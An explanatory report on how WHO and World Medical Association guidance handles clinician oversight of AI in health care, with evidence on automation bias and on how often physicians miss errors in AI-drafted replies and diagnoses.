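# Clinician oversight and human autonomy in international guidance on AI for health care

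## The international guidance and its terms

Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, suggest diagnoses, write notes and answer patients' questions. In the European Union (EU), 74% of countries use AI in medical imaging, disease detection and support for clinical decisions, and 63% offer patients a chatbot, according to a joint report from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the EU, covered by the Emirates News Agency (WAM) in *74% of EU countries use AI tools in health services* (2026). The WHO, which is the United Nations agency for health, and the World Medical Association (WMA), a confederation of national medical associations that speaks for physicians, have each set out how far people should stay in charge of this work. Both hold that people should keep control of medical decisions.

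WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), the main text on the subject, describes a pilot programme in the United States that shows what control means in daily work. Several health systems tested a model that drafts doctors' replies to patients. When a message arrives, the model displays a draft based on the message and a version of the patient's electronic record. The purpose is to relieve staff who field thousands of messages a day. According to WHO, the hospitals used the tool for only some questions, and the drafts needed heavy editing.

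Suppose a patient writes that her new tablets make her dizzy, and an AI model drafts a reply advising her to stop taking them. Her doctor, who knows why she needs the tablets, deletes that advice and asks her to come in that afternoon. Clinician oversight is the doctor's review of the draft, with the power to change or reject it. Deleting the advice is an override. The doctor also holds final authority, the power to make the decision that determines the patient's care, because the patient receives the doctor's version. If the hospital let the software send its drafts unread, the same model, unchanged, would become autonomous AI, because its output would take effect on a patient's care without a clinician reviewing that case first. Medical associations prefer the term augmented intelligence for AI designed to support human judgement rather than replace it.

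This kind of oversight can fail in practice. A hurried doctor may approve the draft without correcting the bad advice (automation bias), and a doctor who has relied on drafts for years may lose the ability to spot the mistake (skills degradation). The need for heavy editing also does not establish how good the drafts are. WHO also cites a US study in which independent evaluators compared answers from a ChatGPT-powered chatbot and from physicians to 195 questions from an online forum, and preferred the chatbot's in nearly 80% of cases. The evaluators were judging written answers, though, and a forum answer carries less risk than a reply to a patient whose treatment depends on it.

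### What a large multi-modal model is

The drafting tool is a large multi-modal model (LMM). WHO defines an LMM as a type of generative AI that accepts one or more types of input and generates varied outputs, which need not match the input type. Generative AI learns patterns from data and uses them to produce new content. For example, a doctor might give an LMM an X-ray and a typed question and get back a written report.

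Because the definition includes the words "one or more", WHO counts a large language model, the kind of system behind the early chatbots, as an LMM even though it takes in and returns only text. An ordinary text chatbot therefore falls under the guidance. WHO also uses "general-purpose foundation model", the term common in legislation, for the same thing, but cautions that nobody had yet shown such models to be good for general purposes. Sonicki (2024), in *Large multi-modal models*, called the abbreviation "LMM" ambiguous, partly because statisticians already use "multimodal" to describe the shape of a distribution.

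WHO had two reasons for treating LMMs separately from earlier medical AI, and the first is their range. By the time WHO wrote its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks. These older models can do only what their training data and labels prepared them for, and need retraining on different data to do anything else. An LMM can take on many tasks, including some it was not explicitly trained for. WHO describes a long-term aim of developing a "generalist" medical model that a clinician could direct to a new task by explaining it in everyday language.

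That range makes oversight harder to plan. A hospital that buys software to find one abnormality on one kind of scan can measure how often the software misses it and tell its radiologists what to look out for. No hospital can do this for every question a doctor might ask an LMM.

The second reason is how an LMM presents its answers. Most earlier algorithms neither needed nor invited the user to take part, whereas an LMM converses, and people readily attribute human qualities to it. WHO observes that many users accept its responses uncritically because they look authoritative. The training partly explains this. A language model predicts the next word from the preceding words and the patterns it has learnt, and developers then refine it by having people rank its responses, so that it produces more of what people value. Neither step guarantees that an answer is true, so a false answer (a "hallucination")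 reads as fluently as a correct one, and in some diagnoses there may be no confirmatory test that would expose it.

One study that WHO cites found that language models invented material 3% to 27% of the time when researchers asked them to summarise a simple set of facts. Those rates are for models from before January 2024, so they are a poor guide to the models on sale now. A lower error rate would not make each error easier for a reader to spot, though. Rarer errors in equally confident prose may be harder to catch, because the reader has less reason to expect them.

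### From the 2021 principles to the 2024 guidance

WHO's work on the subject began before chatbots were in wide use. According to WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the organisation's overview of its AI work, experts deliberated for eighteen months over the first guidance. WHO published it in June 2021, with six principles on which the experts had reached consensus. In brief:

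- Protect autonomy: humans stay in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, and people understand what part AI plays in their care.
- Promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest: designers meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy, for well-defined uses.
- Ensure transparency, "explainability" and intelligibility: the public has enough information to debate a system before its design or deployment, and explanations suit the people who receive them.
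- Foster responsibility and accountability: properly trained people use AI under appropriate conditions, with points of human supervision and a means of redress for those it harms.
- Ensure inclusiveness and equity: AI serves people regardless of age, sex, income, ethnicity or ability, in poorer countries as well as rich ones.
- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable: AI is consistent with the sustainability of health systems, the environment and workplaces.

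Human oversight appears twice in this list, in the first principle as a question of who decides and in the fourth as a question of training, supervision and accountability for the result. According to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, a January 2026 article, the principles apply to the programmers who design medical AI as well as to the health workers who use it.

The 2021 experts did not examine generative AI. WHO says there was no evidence at the time that such models would be widely available so soon. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. In June of that year, WHO staff members Pujari, Reis and colleagues (2023) warned in *Artificial intelligence for global health* that language models' responses can appear authoritative. They also reported questions about whether commercial pressure had pushed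 companies to release the models without adequate checks on safety and performance.

WHO applied the same six principles to LMMs. It released the LMM guidance on 18 January 2024, according to WHO's *Headlines*. The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and health-care providers, according to *Public health round-up*. Among other things, WHO wants governments to invest in computing power and public data sets, and to open them to developers who agree in exchange to respect ethical principles. It wants developers to involve patients and health professionals in designing a model from the start, and hospitals to keep LMMs out of settings where they are unsuitable.

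Some later papers, including *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (2026), date this guidance to 2025, but they most likely refer to the 2024 text. WHO's overview lists the LMM guidance without mentioning a 2025 edition or any changes, and the record in IRIS, WHO's online repository, gives the year as 2024 and the length as 98 pages. WHO did promise in the 2024 text to update it as the technology developed. In September 2026, WHO (2026) announced a separate report on the ethics of AI-related health research, which Rai, in *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research*, describes as a call for stronger and better coordinated review.

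### Developer, provider and deployer

An error in a draft reply may start a long way from the doctor who reads it. WHO therefore divides the life of an LMM into three stages, with an actor at each. The developer builds the general model. Often this is a large technology company, though a university, a national health system or a public–private consortium can also do it. The provider turns the model into a product for a particular purpose, by training it further, by building it into a larger software system, or by adding plug-ins that filter and organise what it produces. The deployer puts the product to use, and may be a ministry of health, a hospital, a pharmaceutical company or a single practitioner. (In this scheme a "provider" is a supplier of software, and a doctor or a clinic is normally a deployer.)

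In the patient messages example, the company that trained the model is the developer. A firm that connected the model to the hospital's record system would be the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. One organisation can fill all three roles. For example, a national health system could train a model on its own data, adapt it and give it to its own doctors. WHO calls this vertical integration.

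At each stage, WHO considers which risks arise, who is best placed to address them and what governments should require. Some faults can be corrected by only one actor. A hospital cannot correct bias in training data it never saw, so WHO assigns that risk to the developer, along with others such as the privacy of the training data and the working conditions of the people who label it. WHO expects risks to appear in use even when developers and providers have done everything properly, because LMMs are unpredictable, their outputs may change over time, and users apply them in ways nobody foresaw. It also concedes that the three parties will probably disagree about who is responsible.

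The chain is weakest when people use general models directly for health questions, with no provider in between to adapt or test the model for medicine. A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a public chatbot is both the deployer and the overseer, and may know nothing about how the model performs on that kind of question.

### The five areas of use

WHO sorts the uses of LMMs in health into five areas, and the clinician's role differs in each. The first is diagnosis and clinical care. A model can propose a rare diagnosis in a complicated case, or give a second opinion in a routine one so that the doctor does not miss the obvious. It can also review a full medical record much faster than a person can. Developers have trained some models specifically for this work, including one on about 30,000 case reports and another on more than 100,000 chest X-rays.

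The second area is patient-guided use, in which people ask a chatbot to explain a condition, consult it as a virtual health assistant, or use it to find a clinical trial. There may be no clinician between the model and the patient, and a rule that a clinician must review every output does not cover conversations that no clinician knows about. WHO points out that a person without medical expertise has no basis for challenging a wrong answer.

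The third area, clerical and administrative work, covers visit notes, discharge summaries, billing codes and translation. AI's appeal here is saving time. In one study that WHO cites, documentation took up a quarter to half of doctors' working time and a fifth of nurses'. One physician reported anecdotally that such software freed up to two hours a day. WHO still advises against fully automating most of these tasks, and thinks checking drafts will probably burden staff less than the current paperwork does. This area is hard to separate from the first, because a mistake in a discharge summary becomes a clinical mistake once the next doctor relies on it.

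The other two areas are less directly related to patient care. In medical and nursing education, a model can simulate a patient with a rare condition so that students can practise interviewing. In scientific research and drug development, researchers use LMMs to summarise papers, analyse data and design new compounds. The World Association of Medical Editors restricts authorship to humans because authors must be accountable for their work, which an AI tool cannot be.

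### Who wrote the guidance, and what force it has

WHO is the official author, though some catalogues list the text under individual contributors, as Malpani, Reis and colleagues (2024). Two WHO staff members, Andreas Reis and Sameer Pujari, led the work, and Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of the Indian Statistical Institute chaired the expert group, whose 21 members came mostly from universities and research bodies, with a few from foundations and civil society. According to the affiliations in WHO's acknowledgements, no member worked for a large technology company that develops LMMs or represented a medical association.

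The guidance is not legally binding on states or doctors. WHO issued it to help member states develop their own policies, and classes ethical principles of this kind as "soft law". A doctor who mishandles an AI output is accountable under national law and professional rules, not to WHO. Some of the content overlaps with binding law, especially on personal data, where more than 150 countries have statutes. The rest gains legal force only if a legislature or regulator adopts it, so WHO places the primary responsibility for setting standards on governments.

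The WMA addresses physicians more directly, through its member national associations. Its October 2025 statement is not law either, but its physician-in-the-loop rule is narrower than WHO's principle. The rule gives review and final authority to a licensed physician, whereas WHO's principle does not specify which humans should remain in control.

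## Who makes the final decision

WHO's autonomy principle begins: "Humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions." Controlling a health-care system means choosing its tools, deciding which patients they are used for and withdrawing them when they fail, while controlling a medical decision means choosing what happens to one patient. A hospital can keep one kind of control and lose the other. For example, if it lets software answer patients' messages without staff checking the replies, its managers still control the system because they can switch the software off, but no human controls the medical decision when a reply tells a patient to stop taking her tablets.

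In its 2024 summary of the principle, WHO adds that providers should have the information they need to use AI safely and effectively. ("Providers" here means clinicians and health services, not the software suppliers of WHO's later scheme.) Final authority is worth little without this information. A doctor may have the right to reject an output, but if nobody has told her which patients the model handles badly, she would have to guess when to do so.

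In its full 2021 guidance, which the International Telecommunication Union republished in 2022, WHO accepts that the amount of human oversight may vary with a system's risks, so long as the oversight stays meaningful. Staff might decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, a hospital might vary how much discretion its clinicians keep, or software might offer a ranked list of options instead of a single answer. These measures are meant to let clinicians override the system, and to let people restrict a machine's autonomy and take it back.

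WHO's general test is that giving a machine more autonomy must not undermine the autonomy of people. WHO does not list the decisions that a hospital may automate, but it usefully treats the replacement of human judgement and the loss of human control as separate problems. For example, a clinic that lets software read a scan gives up a human judgement about the image, but it keeps some control if a clinician can still order a second reading.

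For large multi-modal models, WHO comes closer to asking for a person in every decision. It says that impact assessments, which it wants governments to require, can ensure that an application "maintains humans in the loop", so that nobody receives false information from an automated decision or relies on the output uncritically. In the same guidance, WHO describes another approach that governments might choose, in which the burden of proof rises with risk. Its examples of high-risk functions are issuing a prescription and advising a person with severe depression. This approach would not ban automating these functions, because a model might someday meet the higher burden of proof.

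### What the World Medical Association changed in 2025

Until recently, the World Medical Association (WMA) gave physicians much looser guidance. Its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019) said that AI systems augment the care physicians provide and do not replace it. This was partly true by definition, because the WMA used "health care AI" to mean only systems that augment clinicians' work. A system that replaced clinicians fell outside the statement, and the WMA had no rule for it. The statement did not require a physician to review AI outputs, and it did not reserve the final decision to anyone. It asked the WMA's member associations to press for physicians' involvement in developing and managing AI, and for the primacy of the patient–physician relationship.

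In October 2025, the General Assembly of the World Medical Association (WMA) rescinded an earlier text and adopted the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). The main addition is the physician-in-the-loop rule, which requires a licensed physician, not just any user of the software, to review "all AI outputs" and make the final decision before they affect a patient's care. When a team treats the patient, the physician should consult the other professionals but keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. The WMA also holds that final responsibility for diagnosis, indication (the reason for giving a treatment) and therapy must always lie with the physician, though developers, hospitals and regulators share accountability.

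The WMA also added a call for mechanisms that let clinicians and patients question, review or override an output. Another addition is that people should be able to understand a system better the greater its clinical risk and "the degree of autonomy granted" to it. In life-and-death matters where nobody can fully explain the output, the WMA wants extra safeguards. For administrative and educational uses, it asks only for appropriate human oversight.

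The WMA attributes the new principles to lessons from early deployments, without saying which. Generative AI is probably part of the reason. The 2019 glossary covers computer vision and language processing, while the 2025 one includes models that draft documentation and suggest treatment plans. A physician who receives a complete treatment plan has much more to accept or reject than one who receives a marked-up image.

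### Can a physician review every output?

In the preamble to its new statement, the WMA recognises that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, always under human accountability. But if software acts on a patient independently, its output affects the patient's care before any physician has reviewed it. Read literally, this permission and the statement's physician-in-the-loop rule cannot both apply to the same task.

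The scope clause limits the statement to uses in which AI "primarily augments" human decision-making, so tasks that AI performs independently may fall outside it. That reading would make the text consistent, but it would also defeat the rule's purpose. The rule would bind only hospitals that already keep a physician in charge, and a hospital could avoid it by automating more.

On a more charitable reading, the WMA's two sentences are consistent because performing a task is different from acting on the result. For example, software could measure a tumour on a scan without anyone's help, and an oncologist could review the measurement before choosing a treatment. The software would have performed a well-defined task independently, but nothing would have affected the patient's care without review. Many physicians would probably read the WMA this way.

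A rule that physicians must review "all AI outputs" does not cover every case. An insulin pump's AI may adjust the dose every few minutes, and no physician could review each adjustment. Either the rule forbids the pump, or the physician's decision to prescribe it, with limits on the dose, counts as the review. If prescribing counts, a physician can review a whole class of outputs in advance, and "all AI outputs" no longer means each one. Software may also decide the order in which a radiologist reads her scans. She reviews every scan, but a patient at the bottom of the list has already waited longer because of an output that nobody checked.

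The WMA also leaves open how thorough the review must be. If the oncologist has to measure the tumour again herself, the software saves her no time, and if a glance is enough, the rule requires very little. The WMA does not say who decides that a task is well-defined, or on what evidence. It also asks for *human* accountability in the sentence about independent tasks, but insists on the physician's accountability elsewhere.

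The clause on explanations suggests that the WMA expected some systems to act alone, because scaling a requirement to a system's autonomy would make little sense if every output had to wait for a physician. The WMA probably wanted both to set a strict rule and to acknowledge tools that physicians already accept, but did not work out when each should take priority. A hospital therefore cannot determine from the statement whether it may automate a particular task.

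### Review, supervision and audit

Part of the trouble is that "human control" can describe quite different working arrangements. It helps to separate three of them:

- Case review: a clinician looks at the output for each patient before anything happens, and can change or reject it.
- Supervision: the system acts by itself while a clinician watches, with the power to stop it or reverse what it has done.
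- Audit: the system acts by itself, and people later examine a sample of its cases.

The WMA's physician-in-the-loop rule requires physicians to review individual cases, while WHO's wording about overriding a system and taking back its autonomy could equally describe supervision. Both bodies also ask for checks after AI has been used. WHO wants independent auditors to examine any LMM in large-scale use and publish the results, broken down by user characteristics such as age, race and disability. It also suggests that governments enlist health professionals and patients in "human oversight colleges" to make sure clinical models are used appropriately. The WMA asks for a way to track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions, which would show whether physicians ever disagree with the software.

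These arrangements protect different people. Case review can protect a patient from a wrong output, but it also takes a clinician's time for every patient whose output is right. Supervision can protect the patient only if something alerts the clinician in time and the harm is reversible. Audit usually comes too late for that patient and instead protects later patients. It also misses rare errors unless the sample is large. If a system makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000 and a hospital audits 100 cases at random, there is about a 90% chance that the auditors will see no serious mistakes.

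### Which human?

WHO's "humans" could be almost anyone, including a nurse, a patient, a hospital manager or a minister of health. An insurance official who accepts a program's advice to refuse payment for an operation is a human in control of a decision, but few doctors would see that as protecting medical autonomy. WHO heard from the professions before it settled on the word, and its 2021 guidance lists Otmar Kloiber of the WMA and David Stewart of the International Council of Nurses among the external reviewers.

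The WMA has used two different formulas for who holds final authority. Its own statement reserves that authority to a licensed physician. The broader formula appears in a joint statement that the WMA made for the World Health Professions Alliance, which brings together the international bodies of 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health*, addressed to the 79th World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, states that regulation must ensure that "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority".

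An earlier version, the World Health Professions Alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement* (2025), which the WMA delivered to WHO's Executive Board, contains the same demand. It cites the WMA's policy to support the view that AI must not replace the relationship between patients and health professionals. (The alliance dates the policy to February 2025, most likely by mistake, since it seems to be the one of October 2025.) The joint statement is more generous to other professions than the policy it cites.

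The difference would matter in an ordinary pharmacy. Suppose software warns that two of a patient's medicines may interact, and the pharmacist dismisses the warning because she knows the patient has taken both safely for years. Under the joint statement, she is using her authority as a licensed professional. Under the WMA's rule, a physician should have reviewed the warning before it affected the patient's care. Applied literally, that rule would send many small decisions back to physicians, including some that national law already lets pharmacists and nurses make. The joint statement avoids this but doesn't specify who decides when a nurse and a physician disagree about an output, whereas the WMA's rule gives that decision to the physician.

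A physicians' association has an obvious interest in saying that physicians should make the final decision. The position could still be right, because a patient with several illnesses may well need one person responsible for all of her treatment. The argument is weaker where patients rarely see a physician.

### An AI that sorts chest X-rays

WHO had such places in mind in 2021 when it recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening and triage for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and the certainty of the evidence is low. WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline. In June 2025, WHO approved six products for screening, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

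The software gives each image a score for abnormality, and the people who run the programme choose a threshold. Anyone whose image scores above it has further tests for tuberculosis. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* supports using the software because trained readers are scarce and their readings vary, both between readers and from one day to the next. Three independent evaluations also found that the software's accuracy was in a similar range to that of human readers. WHO acknowledges that the software checks only for tuberculosis and would miss another lung disease that a person might notice.

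Suppose a programme uses software to read the X-rays of 1,000 people who feel well, 20 of whom have tuberculosis. WHO compared such products at a threshold that catches 90% of cases. At that threshold, the software flags 18 of the 20, along with some healthy people, and a laboratory test can then correct the false alarms. The other two people with tuberculosis go home without a clinician having looked at their X-rays, so the software made the final decision for them.

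In triage, the patient has come to a clinic, usually because she is ill. If the result is negative, staff still see her and investigate other causes. WHO assessed screening and triage separately, partly because missing a disease has different ethical consequences for people who sought care and people who did not.

Is this compatible with WHO's own autonomy principle? It is if control of the system is enough. People choose the software, set the threshold and decide who gets the next test, and they can lower the threshold if they would rather test more healthy people than miss a case. That choice is difficult in itself. Scott (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer aided*, describes the right threshold for screening in the community, where fewer people have the disease, as still unclear. But if humans must control each medical decision, the two people who went home are a problem. A separate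 group of experts wrote the tuberculosis recommendation, so it is no official interpretation of the principle. It is still good evidence that WHO does not insist on case review everywhere. (An LMM that wrote full reports on the same X-rays would fall under the 2024 guidance, with its preference for humans in the loop.)

The WMA's 2019 statement gave no guidance on software that replaces a human reader. Its new statement does, and on the strict interpretation a physician must review the output for all 1,000 people before anyone is sent home. A well-staffed hospital could comply by letting the software order the queue while radiologists read every image, but a district with no radiologist, which needs the software most, could not. The charitable interpretation doesn't help either, because sending someone home is acting on the result. The programme complies only if a "well-defined task" can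 include acting on the result, and the WMA has not said that it can.

The joint statement is easier to satisfy. A nurse running a screening session could hold final clinical authority if she were free to send a man with a bad cough for a laboratory test despite his low score, even if she didn't review everyone else's score. If only technicians ran the session and no licensed professional could overrule the machine's score, it would be hard to say that anyone had retained authority.

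### Why a person should decide

These texts rely on three moral arguments about responsibility, patients' values and trust. The arguments do not all support the same degree of human involvement.

The argument from responsibility is that somebody must answer for a medical decision, and a machine cannot. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may have too little control over its behaviour to deserve the blame for it. Giving a physician the final decision appears to close that gap. But Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power to argue that the nearest human operator tends to take the blame for a failure that they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A physician who signs off 200 AI reports in a morning is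 in a similar position.

Defenders of human authority can reply that the remedy is to give physicians real control, with the time and information to use it, and to hold others accountable for what physicians cannot control. The WMA partly supports this by asking for accountability in proportion to each party's role. But the reply also weakens the case for having a physician review every output. If people should be responsible for what they control, the director of a screening programme who chose the software and set its threshold can answer for the people it missed, perhaps better than a physician who glanced at their scores.

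Many medical decisions depend on the patient's values as well as on medical facts. One patient with cancer may want the longest possible life, while another would give up some months to avoid a harsh treatment. In *Computer knows best?*, Rosalind McDougall (2019) discussed IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. She argued that if such a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to paternalism, with the computer rather than the doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

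A doctor will not necessarily do better than a program. Doctors misjudge what their patients want, and a program could ask every patient the same careful questions and adjust its ranking of treatments to the answers. McDougall saw this possibility and called for "value-flexible" AI that would support shared decisions. In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied to her that machine learning could make medicine more personal, and that her argument blurs the line between giving advice and making the decision. His point about advice is a good one, since a fixed ranking does no great harm if the patient and her doctor are free to ignore it, but it is less certain how free they are in practice. WHO reports experiments in which chatbots gave inconsistent moral advice but still influenced people's moral judgements, even when the people knew that the advice came from a chatbot.

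This argument strongly supports having a human decide on treatment, but it favours the patient above anyone else. It has little bearing on whether an X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis, which does not depend on anybody's values. Values do matter in setting the threshold for further testing, because someone must weigh missed cases against needless tests. The programme and the public it serves should make that choice.

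Joshua Hatherley argued in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. Trusting a doctor, unlike relying on a bridge to hold, involves expecting the doctor to care whether we recover. Hatherley concluded that relationships in medicine may suffer a deficit of trust if patients have to depend on AI for medical decisions. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied in *Trust does not need to be human* (2021) that this argument assumes trust is always between people. They defined trusting a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control, which a physician can do without supposing that the system cares about anyone.

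Their definition describes well how a physician comes to trust a tool. It is less useful for Hatherley's worry about the patient, because she wants somebody to be concerned with how she fares and the definition doesn't require that. Yet her physician can be concerned without reading every output. Patients already trust doctors who send blood to a laboratory and act on the result. A pretence of review would damage that trust. If a patient believes that her doctor examined the scan when the doctor only approved the software's report, she is relying on a judgement that nobody made.

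## How a clinician checks an AI output, and how errors get through

The World Medical Association requires a physician to review AI outputs but does not say what a review consists of. In practice, a review has four steps, and a wrong output reaches the patient only if it gets through all of them. The clinician sees the output alongside part of the patient's record, compares it with her own view of the case if she has formed one, looks for evidence that could confirm or refute it, and then accepts, edits or rejects it.

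How often that happens depends on two numbers:

errors reaching patients = AI error rate × share of errors missed

In an example with invented figures, a hospital's software handles 1,000 cases and gets 80 (8%) of them wrong. The doctors who review its outputs catch 48 (60%) of the errors, and the other 32 reach patients.

A supplier can measure the software's error rate on test cases before anyone buys it. The share of errors that doctors catch depends on the doctors, their workload and the design of the screen, so a hospital has to measure it on its own staff. That share may also fall when the error rate does. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a better model gets only 4% of cases wrong. The doctors now see an error once in 25 cases instead of about once in 12, come to trust the software, and catch only 20% of its errors. Of the 40 errors in 1,000 cases, 32 still reach patients,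 so patients are no safer with the better model.

This calculation is crude because it counts a wrong dose the same as a wrong appointment time and leaves out the harm doctors do by overriding correct outputs. Still, a hospital's promise that a doctor will review every case means very little until someone measures the share of errors that doctors miss.

### From the screen to the decision

In the patient messages example, the doctor sees the patient's question and a draft reply, with the record perhaps a click away. She can make two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes in its summary of the research on automation. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the screen is false. The doctor can send a bad reply even if she agrees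 with every sentence in it, for example if the draft tells the dizzy patient to stand up slowly and drink more water but leaves out that she needs her blood pressure measured.

A doctor who reads the AI's answer first may never find out what she would have thought without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

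These figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the product was simulated and its suggestions were wrong unusually often. But even the very experienced readers, who could see the same images as the supposed AI and had the skill to read them, rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

Radiologists can check an AI output against the image, but other clinicians may have no independent evidence, or none they can reach in time. A doctor checking the discharge summary of a patient she treated can compare it with what she remembers, but a colleague checking a summary of 400 pages of old records would have to read the records, which is the work the software was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Those are the outputs for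 which a hospital most needs a second judgement.

The fluent wording that worries WHO plausibly increases automation bias too, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

The last step is deciding whether to accept the output, which may take one click, or correct it, which takes typing and thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The participants were not treating patients, but there is little reason to think that a tired doctor would be less deterred by the extra effort.

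A clinician can check an AI output only as thoroughly as time allows. According to *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, one set of systems took about a minute to draft a note for a 15-minute visit, while clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a clinic's schedule allows only for the drafting time, clinicians have no time to review the notes.

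### Errors in drafted messages and notes

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a situation very close to the dizzy patient's case. They gave 20 primary care physicians a set of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and examined whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reported that all but one of them sent at least one reply containing an error.

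According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and the number apparently depended on the message. Yet 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe.

If 13 to 15 physicians in 20 miss an error, 65% to 75% of errors get through. In the hypothetical hospital with 80 errors, that would be 52 to 60 errors instead of 32. The figures also imply that many physicians edited a faulty draft and left the error in. They may have been improving the tone or correcting something else, so an edited draft is weak evidence that anyone checked the medical content.

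*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It finds that in pilots in live clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. This is more reassuring than if they had sent the drafts unread, but the usual measures in these studies, such as how much of the text changed, don't distinguish a corrected dose from a friendlier greeting.

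Simulations are also limited because physicians don't know the patients. They might do better with their own patients, whose history they know, or worse when they have forty messages waiting.

Careful checking may also use up the time that AI drafting saves. In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, using a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). If so, some clinics that save time may be doing so by checking the drafts less carefully.

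Review seems to work better for clinical notes, at least those made by speech recognition. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. This is probably partly because the doctor was in the room and remembers the conversation. Speech recognition also tends to produce odd words, which stand out, whereas a symptom invented by a generative model will appear in a well-formed sentence. Consequential errors still persist after review, and omissions may again be the hardest to spot.

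Measuring the errors in such notes is difficult too. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to help write 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A survey like this is cheap and gives a hospital some idea of the AI's error rate, but physicians can report only the errors they notice, so it does not measure how many they miss.

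### The trial in Pakistan

The studies above leave open whether training would solve the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The team reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and everyone could also use conventional resources. About 70% of the participants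 in both groups consulted the AI's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Plain gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
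| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point gap is a statistical estimate adjusted for other differences between groups or cases that might distort the comparison, so it depends on the model the researchers choose. The plain difference between the two averages is 11.6 points, in the same direction. With only 22 doctors in each group, the plain difference is the more cautious figure to quote.

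Either figure may understate the gap in the cases with errors, because the score covers all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the plain gap on the other three would be about 23 points. Some doctors never opened the AI's advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger still.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect comes from wrong information in general, not from automation. A mistaken opinion from a respected colleague or a misprint in a textbook may also mislead a doctor. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so it cannot show that doctors trust a machine more than they trust a person. It also did not measure how closely the doctors examined the advice. Some may have examined a wrong argument carefully and found it convincing.

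The objection is right about the cause, but it does not make the doctor's review a reliable safeguard. If a hospital relies on a doctor to stop AI errors, her failure to stop them matters whatever the reason. The objection does affect the choice of remedy. If people accept confident wrong advice from any source, then teaching doctors to be suspicious of computers will achieve little, and they would gain more from evidence that does not come from the adviser.

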